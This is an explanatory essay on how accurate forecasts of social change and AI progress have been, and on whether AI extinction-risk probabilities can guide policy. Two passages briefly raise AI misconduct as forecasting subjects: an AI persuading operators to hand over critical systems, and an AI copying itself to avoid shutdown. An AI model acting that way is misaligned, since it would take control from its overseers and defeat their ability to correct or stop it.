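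*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023) reports two tournaments that compared social scientists' forecasts with those of such models. The Forecasting Collaborative, a group of researchers led by the psychologist Igor Grossmann, ran both. The organisers gave each team historical data, and the teams made monthly forecasts for the following year of ideological preferences, political polarization, life satisfaction, sentiment on social media, and racial and gender–career bias. In the first tournament, 86 teams submitted 359 forecasts. Six months later, the organisers supplied newer data and invited the teams to update their forecasts. In this second tournament, 120 teams submitted 546 forecasts.

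On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than the simple models or the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. The first tournament began in the spring of 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic was disrupting nearly everything the teams were trying to predict. The same disruption affected the models' forecasts, which used no information about the pandemic, so one might have expected theories of social change to be especially helpful then.

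Teams tended to be more accurate if they had published on the subject, combined several disciplines, used simpler models and relied on past data. These are correlations, so they don't prove that a weak team would improve by adopting these practices. The last two fit the overall result, since a team that uses a simple model and past data is using roughly the same method as its rival.

The same researchers ran a parallel study of psychologists' predictions about society. One of them told PsyPost (2023) that the tournament results had been "similarly disappointing", though they also argued that poor predictions do not make social science useless for informing the public and policy. That seems right, since a doctor may understand why a patient has a fever without being able to predict the patient's temperature next month. Being unable to predict is a problem mainly for someone who offers forecasts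 because they can explain causes.

### Old predictions about technology

There are far more old predictions about technology than about borders, but their accuracy is hard to check. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, explains why. Most of the old forecasts are too imprecise to score. Others are precise enough, but the information needed to judge them is secret, hard to find or unreliable, or the agency that measured the quantity has stopped doing so.

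The review quotes a 1977 prediction about the average fuel efficiency of American cars. To score it, a judge would need to know whether "average" covers all cars on the road or only new ones, and whether the figure comes from a laboratory or from real driving. A 1980 forecast is easier to judge. It put the world's population at 6.35 billion in 2000, up from 4.1 billion in 1975. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was about 4% too high, while a forecast of no change would have been off by two billion. Neither the 1977 prediction nor the 1980 forecast gives a probability, so even a complete collection of such forecasts could not show how well calibrated the forecasters were.

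Modern collections of forecasts have a related problem. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review published by an investor, grades its own predictions about the coming year. Of 59 predictions made from 2018 to 2024, it counts 31 as right, 8 as partly right and 20 as wrong. Without a probability for each event and a rival forecast for comparison, this 53% hit rate could reflect considerable skill or none. Many of the predictions concerned unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition, and getting half of those right could be impressive. But the report notes that someone who predicted nothing unusual would also score well.

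### Technology forecasts from 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament avoided most of these problems. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025, as the institute reported in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. (The tournament also asked for probabilities of human extinction, which do not resolve in any useful way.)

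Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the resolved questions. Both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But the individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that kept moving slowly in the same direction.

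The median forecast on each question was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. There is weak evidence that the medians beat a forecast of "no change", but no sign that they beat trend extrapolation.

Some of the biggest errors were about AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The table includes three other tests on which AI did better than most participants expected.

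| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold-medal level by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Four such surprises in the same direction are harder to attribute to bad luck than one would be. But they are not four independent mistakes, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI research in 2022 was likely to get all four wrong.

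The same forecasters who underestimated progress in AI overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. For machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air, the median forecasts were 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes a year. The machines captured 0.01 million tonnes, so the forecasts were 32 and 60 times the actual amount. Adjusting every forecast towards faster progress would have improved the AI forecasts but made the climate technology forecasts worse.

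### One year of AI

Forecasts of AI might be more accurate over one year than over three. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, answering between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. They were not typical of the public, or even of AI researchers. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

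The research group Epoch AI compared the forecasts with the outcomes. The first five rows below are benchmarks, standard sets of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. Annualised revenue is a company's current rate of income projected over a full year. The starting values include the results of o3, a model OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
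|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
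| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was more accurate than a forecast of "no change" on every benchmark, but only narrowly on SWE-bench Verified, where it missed by 7 points and "no change" would have missed by 9. It was also more accurate on revenue, despite being too low by nearly half. On public concern, "no change" was much better. Most respondents probably expected concern to grow but stay low, and even that modest rise was too large. Only a handful gave figures well above the median.

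The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. When OpenAI announced o3, the best known score rose from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median made afterwards was about 10% above it. Combining the two groups produced a figure close to the result, though neither group's median was that accurate.

The revenue forecasts were the most strikingly wrong, partly because extrapolating the trend would have been wrong too. The survey's starting figure was out of date, and the companies' actual annualised revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents reasoned that revenue would double or triple. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion, but revenue grew 4.8-fold. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence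 that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. She noted that people usually expect the opposite errors.

Respondents also estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its own ratings of the dangers its models posed. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. The medians' average Brier score is about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, although three questions are far too few to judge skill. A fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

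Some people gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The ranges contained it about 86% of the time for RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, 70% for Cybench and only 58% for revenue. The average over the seven questions in the table was about 77%, close to 80%. A forecaster might therefore be fairly well calibrated across the whole survey but badly overconfident about revenue, even if that is the only number an investor wants.

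### What 2026 has added

The AI Futures Project invited people to repeat the exercise in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, but a survey about the end of 2026 had no final results in early December. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) provides earlier evidence. In 2025, the institute began this three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

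So far, the panel has underestimated AI progress, as the tournament did. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute reported that only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by 2030. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had reached 53% on the benchmark by the end of 2025. Todd, who is on the panel, includes his own errors. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. His forecast was more optimistic than most of the panel's, but AI had scored 94% by September 2026.

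Panellists also forecast the length of tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Most expected three hours by the end of 2026, but AI reached that in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, but it passed $100 billion in July.

Even forecasters known for bold predictions can underestimate growth. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast progress. Its revenue forecast was close at first. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, also from the AI Futures Project, reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion in 2025, against $18 billion in the scenario. For September 2026, the scenario gave the largest AI company $38 billion, but Todd reports that Anthropic had about $65 billion. He adds that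 events as a whole have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's speed, so the scenario was too fast overall even though its revenue forecast was too low.

AI researchers did no better on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median guess for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Problems was about 2054. AI helped prove one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, less than two years after the survey.

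Most forecasters were right about one thing, however. They expected little visible effect on national output and employment by 2026, and there has been little. These are large, slow quantities, and "no change" was a good forecast for them even while the technology itself was changing fast. (Whether benchmark scores are a good guide to such effects is a separate problem of measurement.)

Todd traces his early errors to two causes, both of which show that a trend can be extended in more than one way. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster rate would last, so he picked something between the old rate and the new one. He also read the graphs on the wrong scale. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, extending it in a straight line gives 12% four years later, while assuming it keeps doubling gives 64%. A comparison with trend extrapolation is therefore fair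 only if someone chooses the starting date and the scale before the results are known.

### When long-range forecasts are worth having

A short horizon helps, but how fast the subject changes matters at least as much. Tetlock's specialists could say something useful about nuclear weapons 25 years ahead, while a group of AI enthusiasts made a revenue forecast that was off by nearly half after one year. World population grew by about 1.6% a year from 1975 to 2000. The 1980 forecast implied about 1.8%, and that error of 0.2 percentage points a year had grown to only 4% by 2000. When a quantity may triple or quintuple in a year, a comparable mistake about growth ruins the forecast almost immediately.

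Tetlock and colleagues fitted a curve to their forecasters' errors at 5, 10 and 25 years to project how long the forecasters' skill might last. On the curve, the border forecasters fall to the level of 50–50 guessing just after 50 years, while the nuclear forecasters are still ahead of it after 100. Three points are a weak basis for a century-long projection. Guessing is also easier to beat than the base-rate rule, over which the border forecasters had almost no lead left after 25 years. AI systems have matched the best human forecasters over a few months, but they have no record of comparable length. Alexander writes that researchers still have to find out how the systems' success declines on less traditional questions.

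Slow change is also a mixed blessing. It makes forecasts more accurate, but it makes "no change" more accurate as well, and in the 2022 tournament that rule beat the individual experts. A forecaster adds something only when cases differ and there are visible reasons why. For nuclear weapons, Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a handful of questions might reproduce most of the specialists' judgments:

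- Does the country have an active weapons programme?
- Does it believe that its existence is under threat?
- Could alliances or treaties calm its fears?
- Could sanctions, military strikes or economic help make it give up?

Two answers of "yes" followed by two of "no" indicate high risk. One participant in 1997 reasoned similarly, writing that many states could build a bomb but that powerful forces deterred them, and naming South Asia and North Korea as the likely exceptions. No equally reliable list of questions seems to exist for border changes. Tetlock and colleagues think the science of border changes may be less developed, since building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering and breaking up a state does not. But they offered this explanation after seeing the results, and they accept that people who believe in long-range forecasting still have to prove that it works.

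Forecasters also need to find out when they are wrong. Todd had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025, after seeing the first results, and says his forecasts improved. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the best forecasters in the project's shorter contests spent more time deliberating and updating, and benefited from training in probability and from working in teams. Someone who makes a 25-year forecast at 40 learns the result at 65. They can practise on shorter questions in the meantime, but in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the short questions barely correlated with people's views of the long-term risks, so it was little help in choosing whose long-range forecasts to trust.

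Averaging many forecasts is the cheapest improvement, and some of the benefit is guaranteed. For any yes-or-no question,

average Brier score of the individuals = Brier score of their average forecast + variance of their forecasts

If three people give an event chances of 10%, 30% and 50% and it doesn't happen, their scores are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.25, which average about 0.117. Their average forecast is 30%, which scores 0.09. The difference of about 0.027 is the variance of the three forecasts. Since a variance is never negative, the average forecast can't score worse than the forecasters do on average, even if none of them knows anything about the subject.

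In Tetlock's data, the average forecast was more accurate than most of the individual forecasters on both topics and at every horizon. The benefit of averaging was greatest at 25 years. A more elaborate method starts from the base rate and uses the forecasters' departures from it to estimate how much separate information they have. It did slightly better than simple averaging on the 5- and 10-year questions but slightly worse at 25 years, perhaps because by then most of the disagreement was random noise that cancels out.

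Large crowds can be well calibrated across a wide range of subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms, with horizons from hours to years. Overall, events happened about as often as the crowds had predicted, but in some highly consequential areas the crowds' forecasts were consistently too high or too low. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, but not an error that most of the crowd shares, such as the large one in forecasts of AI revenue for 2025.

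## Probabilities for events without precedent

When Tetlock asked his specialists which countries would build nuclear weapons next, they could draw on the cases of countries that had already built them. People who estimate the probability of human extinction have no earlier cases to draw on, and nobody would be alive to score their forecasts if it happened.

People still use such probabilities in politics, above all in arguments about AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor urged governments not to rely on these probabilities. (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another disaster from which humanity would never recover.) Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can give a policymaker good grounds for believing one figure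 about AI rather than another that is a hundred times smaller. They do not object to these forecasts as academic work, and they largely agree that a unique event can have a probability.

### One event, several reference classes

To estimate the risk that a driver will have an accident, an insurer looks at how often similar drivers have had one. Those drivers are the reference class. But "similar" could mean living in the same city, being the same age or having the same type of car, and each group has a different accident rate. A narrower class resembles the driver more closely but contains fewer accidents to count. The lack of a rule for choosing the right class is known as the reference class problem.

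The problem is mild for car insurance. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the estimate might vary by about 20% depending on the data, which is accurate enough to set a premium. Probabilities are harder to estimate for political events. In 2015, it seemed possible that Greece would have to give up the euro ("Grexit"), but no country had ever left the eurozone, so on a strict view there were no past cases to count.

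Tetlock disagreed, in a passage that Narayanan and Kapoor quote. He pointed out that Grexit could belong to a very broad class (failed negotiations), a narrower one (countries withdrawing from international agreements) or a still narrower one (forced currency conversions). Suppose, using invented figures, that 40% of comparable negotiations fail, 5% of countries in a serious dispute over an agreement leave it, and 15% of governments in similar financial trouble force a new currency on their citizens. A forecaster could then defend any of these figures as the probability of Grexit. Greece kept the euro, but that doesn't settle which figure was best, since all three made that outcome more likely than not.

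A forecaster can look at several classes, choose a figure within the range they give and adjust it for whatever is special about Greece. Tetlock thinks this works even for events that seemed unprecedented, such as the collapse of the Soviet Union or the Arab Spring. Every event is unique in some respect, including the next throw of a die. Nobody has to prove that a forecaster chose the right class for Greece, because the forecaster's record over a few hundred questions will show whether they generally choose well.

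Narayanan and Kapoor accept most of this and describe the difference between Grexit and extinction as one of degree, but they think it is enormous. People have compared human extinction from AI with the extinction of animal species, the effects of AI with those of the Industrial Revolution, and an AI catastrophe with accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these cases helps predict whether someone will build an AI far more capable than people, or lose control of it.

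The choice of comparison seems to matter a great deal to people who forecast events without precedent. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people in the spring of 2023 who disagreed sharply about the danger from AI. The 11 "concerned" participants were all specialists, and nine of the 11 "skeptics" were superforecasters. The skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that when a more intelligent species arrives, it has often been fatal to others, as when humans spread across the continents and many large mammals died out.

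Each starting point is effectively a reference class. Catastrophes almost never happen in the first class but are common in the second. The two groups nearly agreed on whether the technology would arrive. Their median probabilities that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 were 90% and 88%. Yet the skeptics' final median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 0.12%, while the concerned group's was 20%, about 170 times as high.

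### Estimating without past cases

People who understand how something works can sometimes calculate the probability of an event they have never seen. Narayanan and Kapoor take their example from a Sherlock Holmes story, in which Holmes announces that his chance of catching a suspect that night is exactly two-thirds. He can calculate this because he has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon, and the only thing Holmes doesn't know is which one.

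Asteroid impacts are the best real example of estimating the probability of an event without precedent. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how quickly impacts become rarer as their energy increases, so they can estimate the frequency of impacts much larger than any on record. They can also use physics and nuclear test data to estimate how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. But nobody has a reliable way to estimate the chance that people would manage to deflect the asteroid, as the blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*.

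The same method is much weaker when the subject is human behaviour. titotal uses data on more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which attacks become rarer in a regular way as the number of deaths rises. Extending the trend line to the death of all humanity gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next 50 years. titotal recommends not taking this seriously. The observed attacks differ in size by a factor of about a thousand, and the extrapolation goes ten million times further. If the line bends down very slightly, the answer could be a thousand times smaller. The slope also changed a lot during the 50 years, and new weapons could change it again.

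Forecasters of AI have neither physics to rely on, as they do for asteroids, nor data, as they do for terrorism. Several researchers have estimated how much computing power an AI would need to match a person by assuming it needs about as much as a human brain, then making further assumptions about how much a brain uses. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions far shakier than the ones about asteroids. Even if correct, they would help predict only when such an AI might exist, not whether people could control it.

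### The estimates people give

Without a reference class or a theory, people have to rely on judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor call the results "feelings dressed up as numbers", and their main evidence is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which they consider the best exercise of its kind. The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
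|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The AI experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters', but the disagreement within each group is larger. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. The upper-quartile estimate among the AI experts is at least 100 times the lower-quartile estimate among the superforecasters.

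The participants also wrote down their reasons, and Narayanan and Kapoor found no quantitative models behind the figures, especially for what would happen once powerful AI existed. Some forecasters thought an AI might persuade the people who run critical systems to hand over control. Others thought it might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, or leave Earth alone and seek resources in space. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such speculation, but they don't think it gives a forecaster's hunch more authority than anyone else's.

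Small changes in how researchers ask the question can also change the answers enormously, at least among the general public. The tournament's organisers asked 912 American college graduates for percentages, and the median answer for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 2%. According to the organisers' account, quoted by titotal, they then asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1-in-X" after giving examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The median answer fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

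The organisers changed both the format and the examples, so it isn't clear which change mattered more. Most respondents had probably never thought about the question, and experts with settled views might be harder to sway. But whatever the true risk is, at least one of the two answers must be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

### Months of argument

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters changed the other side's forecasts much, although the tournament gave them four months to discuss their reasons and offered money to those who persuaded others. If the forecasters had been working from evidence, one might expect their forecasts to move closer together once they had shared it.

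They find this hard to explain if the participants were carefully weighing faint clues about the distant future, but easier to explain if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when they won't soon be embarrassed by the result. The second explanation fits the finding that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, where they would soon be scored. These participants also overestimated how worried other people were.

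The smaller 2023 study was a more intensive attempt to find out what would change people's minds. Its 22 participants worked over eight weeks, the skeptics for a median of 80 hours and the concerned group for a median of 31. By the end, they could summarise each other's arguments well. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of that movement had nothing to do with the discussion, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said this was because politicians and the public had started to pay attention to the risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

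The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer could be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. They suggest that a big disagreement may rarely depend on a single question, because if it did, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

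Two scientists can disagree for years while one of them is right for good reasons, so the dispute doesn't prove that everyone in it is guessing. But an outsider can't tell from the numbers which one is right, and would normally turn to their track records.

### Does a good record help?

Someone who has an excellent record on elections and suddenly announces that aliens will land within a year would convince hardly anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example to argue that forecasting skill need not carry over to a very different subject. Extinction forecasts also take decades to resolve, if they resolve at all. (Researchers can meanwhile reward people for predicting each other's forecasts, but a whole group may share the same mistake.)

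Tetlock had made a similar concession before the tournament began. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock wrote that forecasting tournaments were poorly suited to this subject because feedback is slow and short-term proxies for the long-term outcome are hard to find.

The tournament's results so far support this. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risks and found that all the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant.

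Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if anyone's estimates deserve weight, the superforecasters' should, because trained forecasters have tended to beat subject experts. Results since then show that the superforecasters underestimated progress on the tournament's four AI tests by more than the experts did. That can't settle whose estimates are better, but it removes an easy reason to prefer the superforecasters' lower ones.

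More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence (roughly, an AI with the full range of human mental abilities) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Can anyone detect exaggerated risks?

The essay's boldest claim is a mathematical argument. Suppose forecaster A gives AI extinction a 1% chance and forecaster B gives it one in a million. A might exaggerate rare dangers ten-thousandfold and still have the better overall record because of slightly better forecasts of everyday events. Narayanan and Kapoor say that no scoring rule penalises such exaggeration enough, and that a systematic exaggeration of rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

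They support this with a thought experiment. Two forecasters, F and G, answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both know the true probability every time. F always reports it. G does too, unless it is below 1%, in which case G reports 1%. F is therefore the better forecaster, but they find that it would take on the order of a hundred million questions for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better under the log score, and a trillion under the Brier score.

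The numbers are so large because F and G answer different questions in this set-up, and F's average advantage per question is tiny compared with the effect of luck. F may happen to get many questions with probabilities near 50%, where even a perfect forecaster scores badly, while G gets many easy ones.

Forecasting tournaments usually give everyone the same questions, and that changes the result completely. F and G then give identical forecasts on 99% of the questions, so they have identical scores there and luck cannot separate them. They differ only when the true chance p is below 1%. In those cases, F's expected advantage under the log score is

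p ln(p/0.01) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.99)

This averages about 0.0025 over all values of p from 0 to 1%. Since only one question in 100 is of this kind, F's average advantage across all questions is about 0.000025. The table compares this advantage with the typical effect of luck on one question, measured as a standard deviation.

| | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| F's average advantage per question | 0.000025 | 0.00000033 |
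| Luck per question, different questions | about 0.3 | about 0.3 |
| Luck per question, same questions | 0.005 | 0.00006 |
| Questions needed, different questions | order of 100 million | order of a trillion |
| Questions needed, same questions | about 110,000 | about 80,000 |

F has a 95% chance of being ahead when its expected lead is about 1.645 times the standard deviation of the total. With the log score and the same questions, that requires (1.645 × 0.005/0.000025)² questions, or roughly 110,000.

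About 99% of those questions contribute nothing to the comparison and are there only because the thought experiment includes events of every probability. A researcher who wanted to catch G would ask only about rare events, and would need about 1,000 of them.

G is also an unusually hard person to catch. When G says 1%, the true chance is 0.5% on average, so G typically exaggerates by a factor of two. Narayanan and Kapoor were worried about people who exaggerate by factors of thousands, and those are much easier to expose. Suppose someone gives 300 independent events a 1% chance each, and none of them happens. If the forecasts were right, the chance of this would be

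0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

If the true chance of each event were one in a million, the chance that none of 300 such events happened would be about 99.97%. That outcome is therefore about 20 times as likely if numbers like B's are right as if numbers like A's are. A fairly small tournament could include 300 questions about coups, currency collapses and disease outbreaks.

The opposite mistake shows up even faster. If one of the 300 events does happen, A's log score on it is 4.6 and B's is 13.8. Even after counting the 299 events that didn't happen, B would need more than 600 further questions about events that don't happen before it caught up with A. Narayanan and Kapoor are right about this difference, and they think it encourages unsure forecasters to give a number from the higher end of their range.

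Scoring rules reward forecasters for averaging the probabilities they consider possible, but this need not make their forecasts too high. Someone who is 40% sure that a risk is 2% and 60% sure that it is 0.002% should report about 0.8% under these rules, although they think the much smaller number is more likely to be right. If their 40% and 60% are reasonable, about 0.8% of such events will happen, so the average is the correct forecast. But the 40% is itself a judgment, and the forecast may be wrong if they made that judgment carelessly.

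### What such a test cannot do

The events in such a test must be independent, or nearly so. Forecasts on three hundred questions about the same pandemic would mostly be right or wrong together, so they would provide only a few separate pieces of evidence. The forecasters must also give precise enough probabilities. Tetlock's nuclear specialists used steps of 10 percentage points, so their forecasts can't show whether they could distinguish a 1% chance from a one-in-a-million chance.

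Very small probabilities are also impractical to test. If none of 300 forecast events happens, a tester can reject a probability of 1% for each but can't tell one in 10,000 from one in a million. Rejecting one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such events, and rejecting one in a million would take about three million. No forecasting tournament could therefore confirm that the chance of extinction is one in a million.

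The greater difficulty, which Narayanan and Kapoor illustrated with the aliens, is that nobody knows how much skill at forecasting other rare events carries over to extinction. A person who can tell a 1% chance of a coup from a 0.01% chance has learned something about coups, and perhaps a general habit of taking small numbers seriously. A bad record would probably be more useful than a good one. If someone's 1% forecasts about coups, currencies and epidemics came true far less than 1% of the time, there would be good reason to distrust their 1% for extinction as well.

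### Which way are the estimates biased?

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high. Many people go into AI research because they believe that AI can change the world, and then work among others who think the same. Among people who work on AI safety, a high estimate can be a sign of commitment to the cause. The forecasting community overlaps with groups that worry about extinction, so even superforecasters may not be a neutral sample. Later forecasters may also stay close to the tournament's published medians because they have nothing better to go on.

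Misplaced modesty can also lead people to exaggerate probabilities. In an example from titotal, a man who knows nothing about volcanoes has to estimate the chance of a huge eruption of the Yellowstone supervolcano within 50 years. He thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't happen, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, or roughly 700 times lower. He took his ignorance as a reason to move towards 50%, although most things that people know nothing about don't happen in a given 50 years.

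Careful reasoning can also produce a forecast that is far too low. In August 2015, the American forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver divided the contest into six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which multiplies to about 1.6%. But a candidate who survives one stage is more likely to survive the next. Trump won the nomination. Arguments that extinction from AI requires a long chain of separate failures can underestimate the risk in the same way if one failure makes the others more likely. titotal adds that people tend to expect the future to resemble the present and may avoid frightening information.

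Nobody has measured how large any of these biases are, so we can't tell from a list of them whether forecasts are too high or too low overall. Narayanan and Kapoor mention reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, but find them less persuasive and set them aside. They justify this on political grounds, arguing that people who want governments to restrict others' freedom have to defend their numbers, and that those people currently cite high ones.

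### Reasons that the public can examine

The essay relies heavily on the principle that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that acts on a forecast therefore owes people an explanation, especially if the policy is expensive and burdens some people much more than others. Someone who publishes odds on a horse race doesn't, because others can ignore them. Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind rules against releasing AI models openly, which would hurt companies and researchers who benefit from open models. If a forecaster can't explain the probability used to justify such rules, the public can't examine the reasoning behind it.

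Narayanan and Kapoor fear that the figures will be used to justify extreme measures, not just to draw attention to a problem. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance means 800,000. Someone who trusts the 1% could use this calculation to justify stopping AI development, for example. Narayanan and Kapoor think no government should take such steps based on a number without a method behind it. They praise the tournament for publishing its participants' reasoning, but think policymakers should ignore surveys that only collect researchers' numbers and report the average.

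Englander, a reader who commented on the essay, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is small. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably make extinction more likely, which is a claim about probabilities. They also wrote that a 15% risk is about a thousand times what they would call optimistic, which implies that an optimistic estimate would be around 0.015%. Englander accepted their advice that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought the policies should also help if the risk is high.

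This seems to be the strongest objection to the essay. The essay's criticism of the estimates applies to 0.01% as much as to 10%, so the case against restrictions has to rest on the burden of proof. Better forecasts wouldn't settle whether that burden should fall on those who want to restrict a technology or on those who want to build it, because that is a question about values.

Another comment under the essay concerns how much prevention to assume when estimating a risk. The chance of an asteroid disaster is lower if people are ready to deflect the asteroid, and it would be silly to cancel the preparations because they had made the risk small. It is easy to say what the asteroid risk would be if nobody did anything, but much harder for AI, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product. Two people who say 5% and 0.5% may just be assuming different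 amounts of effort. A government needs to know how much a particular policy would change the risk, which it can't learn from a single overall probability.

The disputed range matters only for some decisions. One of the skeptics in the 2023 study said that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both are far too high. Someone with that view doesn't need to know who was right in the tournament, though it might matter to someone deciding whether to halt a whole industry.

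### What people would say instead

A government that refuses to use numbers still has to decide how seriously to take the danger. Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten that Narayanan and Kapoor cite and largely accept, defends probabilities for one-off events. Alexander imagines a team of engineers who conclude that people are very unlikely to reach Mars by 2050. People are also very unlikely to reach Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then, but to obviously different degrees. The engineers could invent a phrase for each degree, or they could use numbers such as 5%. On this view, someone who says "unlikely" already has a rough number in mind, and leaving it out only makes it harder for others to disagree.

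Narayanan and Kapoor's own conclusion has the same problem. A government can treat a risk as "negligible" only if it is below some level, and people who dispute that judgment need to know what the level is.

Alexander also argues that a person can give an exact probability without claiming to know much. Someone betting on a fair coin should give heads a 50% chance, and so should someone betting on a coin biased in an unknown direction. The first estimate is based on excellent information and the second on very little, and anyone who wants to know how much information is behind an estimate can ask the person who gave it. By the same reasoning, a person who gives AI catastrophe a 20% chance is reporting their judgment after considering the arguments, not pretending to have measured anything.

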